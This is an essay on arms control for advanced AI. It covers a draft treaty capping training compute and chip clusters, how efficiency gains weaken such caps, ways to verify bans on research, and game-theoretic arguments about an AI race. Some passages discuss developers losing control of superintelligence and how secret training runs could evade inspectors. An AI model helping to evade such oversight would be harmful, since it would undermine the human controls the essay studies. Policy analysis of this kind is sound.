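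The $600 million was a small share of the industry's business. Webber put the industry's exports at over $60 billion a year and its total sales at over $365 billion, so the loss would have been about 1 percent of exports and less than 0.2 percent of sales. The estimate was of lost sales, and the lost profit would have been much smaller.

The treaty put little burden on the companies, though. They did not make chemical weapons, so they did not have to give up any product. The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 sites to file reports, more than 90 percent of them on a simple three-page form, and about 40 sites a year to receive a routine inspection. Webber added that the convention would make other countries do what the United States was already doing. American companies already faced strict export controls, so they stood to gain if their foreign competitors faced them too.

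Opponents of the treaty suspected companies of a worse motive for supporting it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* raised the possibility of more sales of dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called such charges shameful and pointed to the industry's long support for export controls. But the industry was not unanimous. A witness against the treaty read out a letter from the head of Sterling Chemicals, and a surprised Webber replied that another Sterling executive had signed a letter in favour from Webber's association the day before.

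The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26. The president wanted it too, so the vote doesn't show that the companies decided the matter. The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, opposed the convention, arguing that it would expose American business to espionage and red tape, even though the main association of the businesses most affected was asking him to vote for it. His opposition is fairly good evidence for the second claim, that politicians will protect an industry that isn't asking for protection, although some smaller companies did ask.

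### Three reasons to join

Vaynman and Volpe give three reasons why companies accept restrictive regimes, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025):

- Buyers pay a premium for certified goods, as they do for wood with the Forest Stewardship Council's label.
- Companies fear exclusion from a market. The chemical industry in 1997 is the example.
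- The state provides something companies can't provide for themselves. The Kimberley Process, which keeps diamonds that finance wars out of legal trade, relies on customs agencies and border controls.

The table applies these reasons to the four cases.

| Case | Companies' position | Price premium | Fear of exclusion | Help from the state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruisers, 1927 | Against | None | None | None |
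| Biological protocol, 2001 | Mostly against | None | None | Some promised, but companies distrusted it |
| Intrusion software, 2013 | Against the first wording | None | None, and outsiders could take their sales | Little |
| Chemical convention, 1997 | Mostly for | None | Yes | Help with forms and with protecting secrets |

Buyers don't pay extra for solvent from a country that has signed a treaty, so the first reason doesn't explain this case. Fear of exclusion fits all four cases, but companies supported limits in only one of them. A simpler explanation could be that companies oppose limits on what they sell. The shipbuilders would have lost orders for cruisers, while the chemical companies didn't have to give up any of their products.

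The simpler explanation doesn't account for the drug companies, which resisted the biological protocol even though it would not have stopped them from selling anything. The White House sheet lists PhRMA and the biotechnology industry's association among the supporters of the chemical convention in 1997, a year before PhRMA warned about inspections for germ weapons. The companies were evidently willing to accept some inspections. But a microbe is easier to steal than a chemical process, and the protocol had no trade penalty comparable to the convention's for countries that stayed out.

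Suppose a drug company thinks inspections carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing a strain worth $1 billion, an expected cost of $1 million a year. The company will oppose the inspections if staying out costs nothing. If staying out would close markets that earn it $3 million a year in profit, it will support them, even though the risk to its strain is the same.

Negotiators can therefore win over some companies by writing a trade penalty into a treaty. The penalty works only if countries that make up enough of the market are going to join anyway. When the Senate voted on the chemical convention, enough other countries had already ratified it for it to take effect five days later, with or without the United States.

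### Rules that favour large companies

Companies that help to write a limit may write it to suit themselves. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, told the Senate in 1997 that large companies get along well with governments and international organisations, and that this is "a sort of barrier to entry" for smaller ones. Helms added that the industry association had only 191 members, while the convention would affect at least 3,000 businesses. The same paperwork burdens a smaller company more, since $50,000 a year is 0.05 percent of sales for a company that sells $100 million worth of chemicals but 1 percent for one that sells $5 million worth.

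The objection was fairly weak for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Duties depend on tonnage, so the smallest producers have none, and a third of the association's members had sales below $100 million. A biological weapons treaty couldn't exempt small companies this way.

The objection is more serious when members of a club set rules for everyone else. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began partly to keep competition among nuclear exporters fair, and its members imposed stricter conditions on outsiders such as India, which got an exemption only in 2008. Vaynman and Volpe, who want leading states and companies to form a similar cartel for AI, acknowledge that some such arrangements could entrench the leading companies and make it harder for new ones to enter.

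A rule can also favour large companies without anyone intending it. A big security company has lawyers who can apply for export licences, while the researcher in Berlin would have to apply for one herself or keep quiet about the flaw. The first wording of the intrusion software controls would therefore have hurt independent researchers most, although Google was among the companies that campaigned against that wording.

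## Limits proposed for advanced AI

Negotiators of a treaty on advanced AI would have to decide what to limit. They could limit the chips used for AI, the computing used to train a model, research that makes training more efficient, what a finished model can do, or what people do with it.

| What the treaty limits | Can inspectors count it? | Can a state destroy it? | Can a state forbid it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
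| AI chips | Yes, once they find them | Yes | Yes, outside declared sites |
| Training compute | Only by estimate | No, because nobody can undo a finished run | Yes, for future runs |
| Research | No | No | Yes, but it is easy to hide |
| Capabilities | Only by testing a finished model | Not once copies have spread | With difficulty, because nobody can predict them reliably |
| Uses | No | No | Yes, as with poison gas |

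Rules on autonomous weapons limit their use but not the underlying models. The most ambitious proposals start with chips, the only physical objects in the table.

### A draft treaty on compute and chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the articles of a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to control it. The researchers expect that this could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would have a veto.

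The draft caps the training compute of each model.

| Training compute, in operations | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Developers had already exceeded this ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to cap capabilities directly, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

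By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the ceiling, and many of their developers had published the weights. A treaty can't recall published weights, so the draft limits further improvement by banning more than 10²³ operations of additional training on an existing model.

To enforce these caps, the draft requires every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be at a declared site within 120 days. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies would keep their chips, and large data centres would stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Each country would keep a register of its clusters, update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

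The figure of 16 follows from the compute thresholds. An H100 running at half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist with an undeclared cluster could therefore train small models but could not practically reach the banned range.

New chips would be easier to track than old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site. However, China is building its own supply chain.

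At the declared sites, inspectors would check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power and rerunning declared work. The draft lets owners keep running existing models (inference). Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips instead. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI.

The paper proposing the draft agreement acknowledges that no government is ready to sign it. The agreement would also require a large concession from the United States, which would have to propose it and give up its lead in AI.

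### How a fixed cap erodes

A cap on training compute limits how many operations a developer uses but not how well it uses them. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If that continues, a result that takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁵ next year. After two years, a fixed cap of 10²⁵ would allow what

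10²⁵ × 6² = 3.6 × 10²⁶

operations would allow today. Scher and colleagues use a slower estimate of threefold a year, which only delays the problem.

| Years after signing | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁵ cap, at threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 7.8 × 10²⁸ |

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven.

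Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a cap of 10²⁶ would have allowed them.

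Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. A rival that relied on such estimates to verify compliance might wrongly accuse a company of exceeding a limit. Washington and Moscow had this problem with estimates of the yields of underground nuclear tests.

Negotiators could lower the cap every year. To offset sixfold annual gains, a cap of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²³ after two years. The limit on undeclared chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to fewer than three after one year and less than half of one after two. The limit would then begin to affect powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

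### Banning research

The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and ways of training a model across many small clusters that inspectors might miss. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban, from whistleblowers to automated reviews of code. Checking is difficult mainly because experiments can be small. According to a study the paper cites, around half of the algorithmic innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. A laboratory could do that work without reaching the draft's threshold for declaring its chips.

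Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a large cluster to test them. Suppose a secret group uses eight chips to find a training method that seems to halve the compute needed. To test it at scale, the group must either rent time at a declared data centre, where reviewers check the code for unfamiliar methods, or have a large secret data centre of its own.

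Scher thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Governments could also pay informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

A ban on the research might still be useful even if some people broke it. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would reduce the effort that goes into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If efficiency then improved at a tenth of its present rate, a sixfold gain would take ten years instead of one, and a compute cap would stay effective for much longer.

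The guess assumes that people do most of the research. AI companies are trying to automate it, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model but hardly any staff, so there would be few people to interview and few potential whistleblowers.

Automated code review could help inspectors verify compliance while exposing fewer secrets, because the software would report only whether it had found a violation. But this is harder than testing a chemical tank for sarin, because the software would have to judge whether a method is new and whether it matters. Both sides would also have to trust that nobody had tricked or tampered with the software.

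Scher warns that the ban could do harm if governments used these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face free speech challenges.

### Whether large data centres make AI easier to monitor

In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the arms control dead zone, where effective inspections would reveal too much. They reject an international agency that would inspect AI as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants, because checking an AI model would probably require disclosing its algorithms and training data.

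In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that limits on AI in general are hard to set, but argue that superintelligence is an exception. They expect that building it would require enormous data centres, which would be visible to satellites during construction. No army or economy depends on superintelligence, because nobody has it yet. A state could also keep the training clusters separate from its military computers.

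Cheating is easier to detect under a higher cap, because exceeding it takes a larger data centre. The table assumes that a cheater trains for 90 days on H100s at the speed used above. The last column is based on estimates by Scher and colleagues, who think intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100.

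| Size of the secret run | H100s needed | Chance of finding the site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ operations | 13,000 | Good |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1,300 | Unclear |
| 10²⁴ operations | 130 | Poor |

Satellites and other intelligence could help a great deal to enforce a cap of 10²⁶, but not the draft's cap of 10²⁴. Efficiency gains also reduce the number of chips a cheater needs. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a project that needs 13,000 H100s today would need about 2,200 next year and 360 the year after. The largest projects are more visible now than the dead-zone argument implies, but that may last only a year or two unless something slows the research. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

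Finding a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing. The same building can train a new model or run an existing one to answer questions from millions of customers, which is called inference. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange much more data for training than for inference, so inspectors could require slow cables between chips to make training impractical. That may work less well for reinforcement learning, because much of the computing is inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, and training then favours the successful ones.

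Vaynman and Volpe's objection applies most strongly to the training runs the draft permits. For any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer must show inspectors all its training code and data. The inspectors may not take storage devices out of the building, but they can remember what they read. A complete ban on training at a site would expose much less, because inspectors would only have to confirm that no training was happening.

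Military and intelligence data centres are harder to inspect. The draft proposes less intrusive inspections for them, with more automated checks and less access for foreigners, even though these are the sites where a rival would most expect to find a secret project.

### What companies learn first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each found them while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before the public and are withholding their methods.

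A treaty banning models with this ability would have come too late, because the companies discovered the ability only after the models existed. The US government could respond because the companies told it about the ability. A foreign government that wanted to verify a limit on such models would have depended on what the companies and the US government chose to share.

Vaynman and Volpe assume that breakthroughs will be fairly visible because commercial developers have reasons to publicise them. This case only partly supports that assumption. The public learned that the weaknesses exist, but the companies did not name the algorithms.

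The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

A limit on how fast AI capabilities grow requires a way to measure them. Suppose a regulator measures the longest task a model can complete, in hours of human work, and allows that length to double once a year. A company trains a model that can do four-day tasks, up from one-day tasks the year before. The company has broken the limit but may not know until it tests the finished model. If the law only forbids releasing the model, the company can still use it internally, including for research on the next one.

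The usual objection to a national limit is that foreign competitors would catch up. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States alone paused, or in about a year if American companies alone slowed to half speed. It might take longer if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American work. A law authorizing a national limit would also help the United States negotiate with China, because the government can't credibly promise a limit that it has no power to impose on its own companies.

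Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which would give the government a much narrower power. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the government could stop the release or use of a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. A judge in Washington would decide.

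A high threshold protects developers from arbitrary orders, but the word "imminent" excludes many cases. Anthropic and OpenAI said the cryptographic weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. If that is right, the models that found them would probably not have met the threshold on those grounds, even though the discovery was serious enough to take to the government first.

### A cartel of states and companies

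Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel whose rules make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, instead of trying to limit AI itself. Military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and keep records of their decisions that auditors can follow. The cartel would sell advanced military AI only to countries that adopted the same rules, much as nuclear suppliers require safeguards from their customers.

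Proponents of limits on advanced AI think companies would accept the rules because governments are major buyers and can make compliance a condition of military contracts. This incentive is weaker for companies with mostly civilian customers.

If the rules required a watermark in any software that controls a ship's weapons, an inspector who found the mark on a cargo ship would know that it was really a warship. But a navy that wanted to disguise a warship would leave the mark out, so its absence would prove little. Vaynman and Volpe would add regular audits, and they expect the markings to become costly to remove once they are built into everyone's systems. The audits would still need some of the access that makes ordinary arms control difficult.

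They also list four conditions without which cheating would be too tempting. Members must be unable to keep a secret lead for long, cheating must bring only modest gains, and the rules must not expose strategically important company secrets. Being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work, must also not give one state the means to eliminate its rivals.

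A cartel of this kind could make an arms race easier to follow, but it would do little about the main danger the draft treaty is meant to prevent, which is a civilian model that its developer could not control.

### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, the race to build it is too dangerous for the United States to enter. They are answering people who want the United States to build it before China for the sake of that advantage. China or Russia might attack American data centres to stop the project. If the project succeeded, its developers might lose control of something stronger than any army. If they kept control, a few people would have the power to overthrow their own government.

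They conclude that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In their example, each side gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other side holds back. Restraint is then worth 10p, and racing is worth

2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

so restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these numbers, even poor verification would be enough.

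The result depends almost entirely on what a state gets by racing alone. Suppose that is worth 12 instead of 2, and p is the probability that the other side holds back. Racing is then worth 1 + 11p, which is always more than the 10p from holding back. Each side would race however much it trusted the other, and both would end up with 1 instead of the 10 they would get if both held back.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development has this second structure when certain payoff conditions hold. His computer-checked proofs show that this conclusion follows from the conditions, but not whether the conditions describe Washington and Beijing. He also compares AI with past arms control successes on eight dimensions and judges it less favourable for coordination on most of them. His results allow cooperation to last in a repeated game under some conditions, and earlier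 work suggests that patience and the ability to detect cheating help.

Katzke and Futerman give another example that is less encouraging for their case. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build it, which the United States considers as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds it. To prevent this, an agreement would have to bring the American estimate of the chance that China will build it below 10 percent, which would be hard if a secret project needed only a few hundred chips.

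In another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state disarm a nuclear rival, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably. If he is right, a state would gain less from winning the AGI race than the race's advocates hope, and losing would be less of a threat to its survival.

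The two arguments for cooperation therefore rest on opposite assumptions. Katzke and Futerman's ban makes sense if being first is decisive, while Vaynman and Volpe's cartel can work only if it isn't. A government that doesn't know whether being first is decisive has some reason to want an agreement either way, but will find it harder to choose which one to negotiate.

### Negotiating now or waiting

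In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) argues that calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are unrealistic. He thinks an agreement on AI requires governments to see the same danger, agree that they must deal with it, and keep the number of participants small. The Cuban missile crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a shared fear of nuclear war. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, and in August 2026 he saw little willingness in China or Russia to discuss the risks seriously.

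Lewis also warns that China might negotiate in order to slow the United States. He says that in talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A compute cap could work the same way. A ceiling of 10²⁵ operations would have allowed DeepSeek-V3 while prohibiting any larger American training run.

Since Lewis wrote, Xi Jinping has called for coordination on AI safety, while Donald Trump has opposed global rules. Lewis could reply that a country that is behind would naturally call for coordination. A better test of China's intentions would be whether it accepts a limit that also constrains its own companies, or lets foreigners check where its chips are.

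For germ weapons, Lewis would ask what needs to be added to existing agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention already covers a pathogen that AI helped to design, because it bans germs based on their purpose, whatever their origin. But it has no inspections, and AI doesn't make hidden laboratories easier to find. Lewis argues that germ weapons remain hard to use even if AI makes them easier to design, since they may infect the attacker too. That risk is more likely to deter armies than people who don't care whom they infect.

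Lewis doesn't want company leaders to take part as the equals of states, because he thinks talks would turn into seminars. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), by the organisers of a new initiative, argues the opposite, that governments, AI companies and security experts must shape the technology together before today's choices constrain them. Without advice from companies, negotiators would know little about what the newest models can do. The chemical weapons treaty offers a compromise, in which companies helped write and test the inspection rules but only states signed.

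Scher and colleagues give a more specific reason to act early. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to watch everyone who might train another and also everyone who might run the existing one, which takes far fewer chips. Similarly, multiple-warhead missiles were easiest to ban before their testing was finished.

The strongest reason to wait is that nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. To guard against an uncertain danger, the draft's ceiling would immediately rule out new models that use about as much compute as ones people were already using in 2025. But waiting keeps the option of a later ban only if inspectors could still enforce it, and every gain in efficiency makes a violation easier to hide.

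Governments could start with a smaller step. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version of their plan that begins with transparency and confidence-building. An early stage could be a shared register of large data centres and the chips in them. The register would not stop training, but it would give a later treaty a baseline, which the United States and the Soviet Union never had for the short-range nuclear weapons they promised to cut in 1991.
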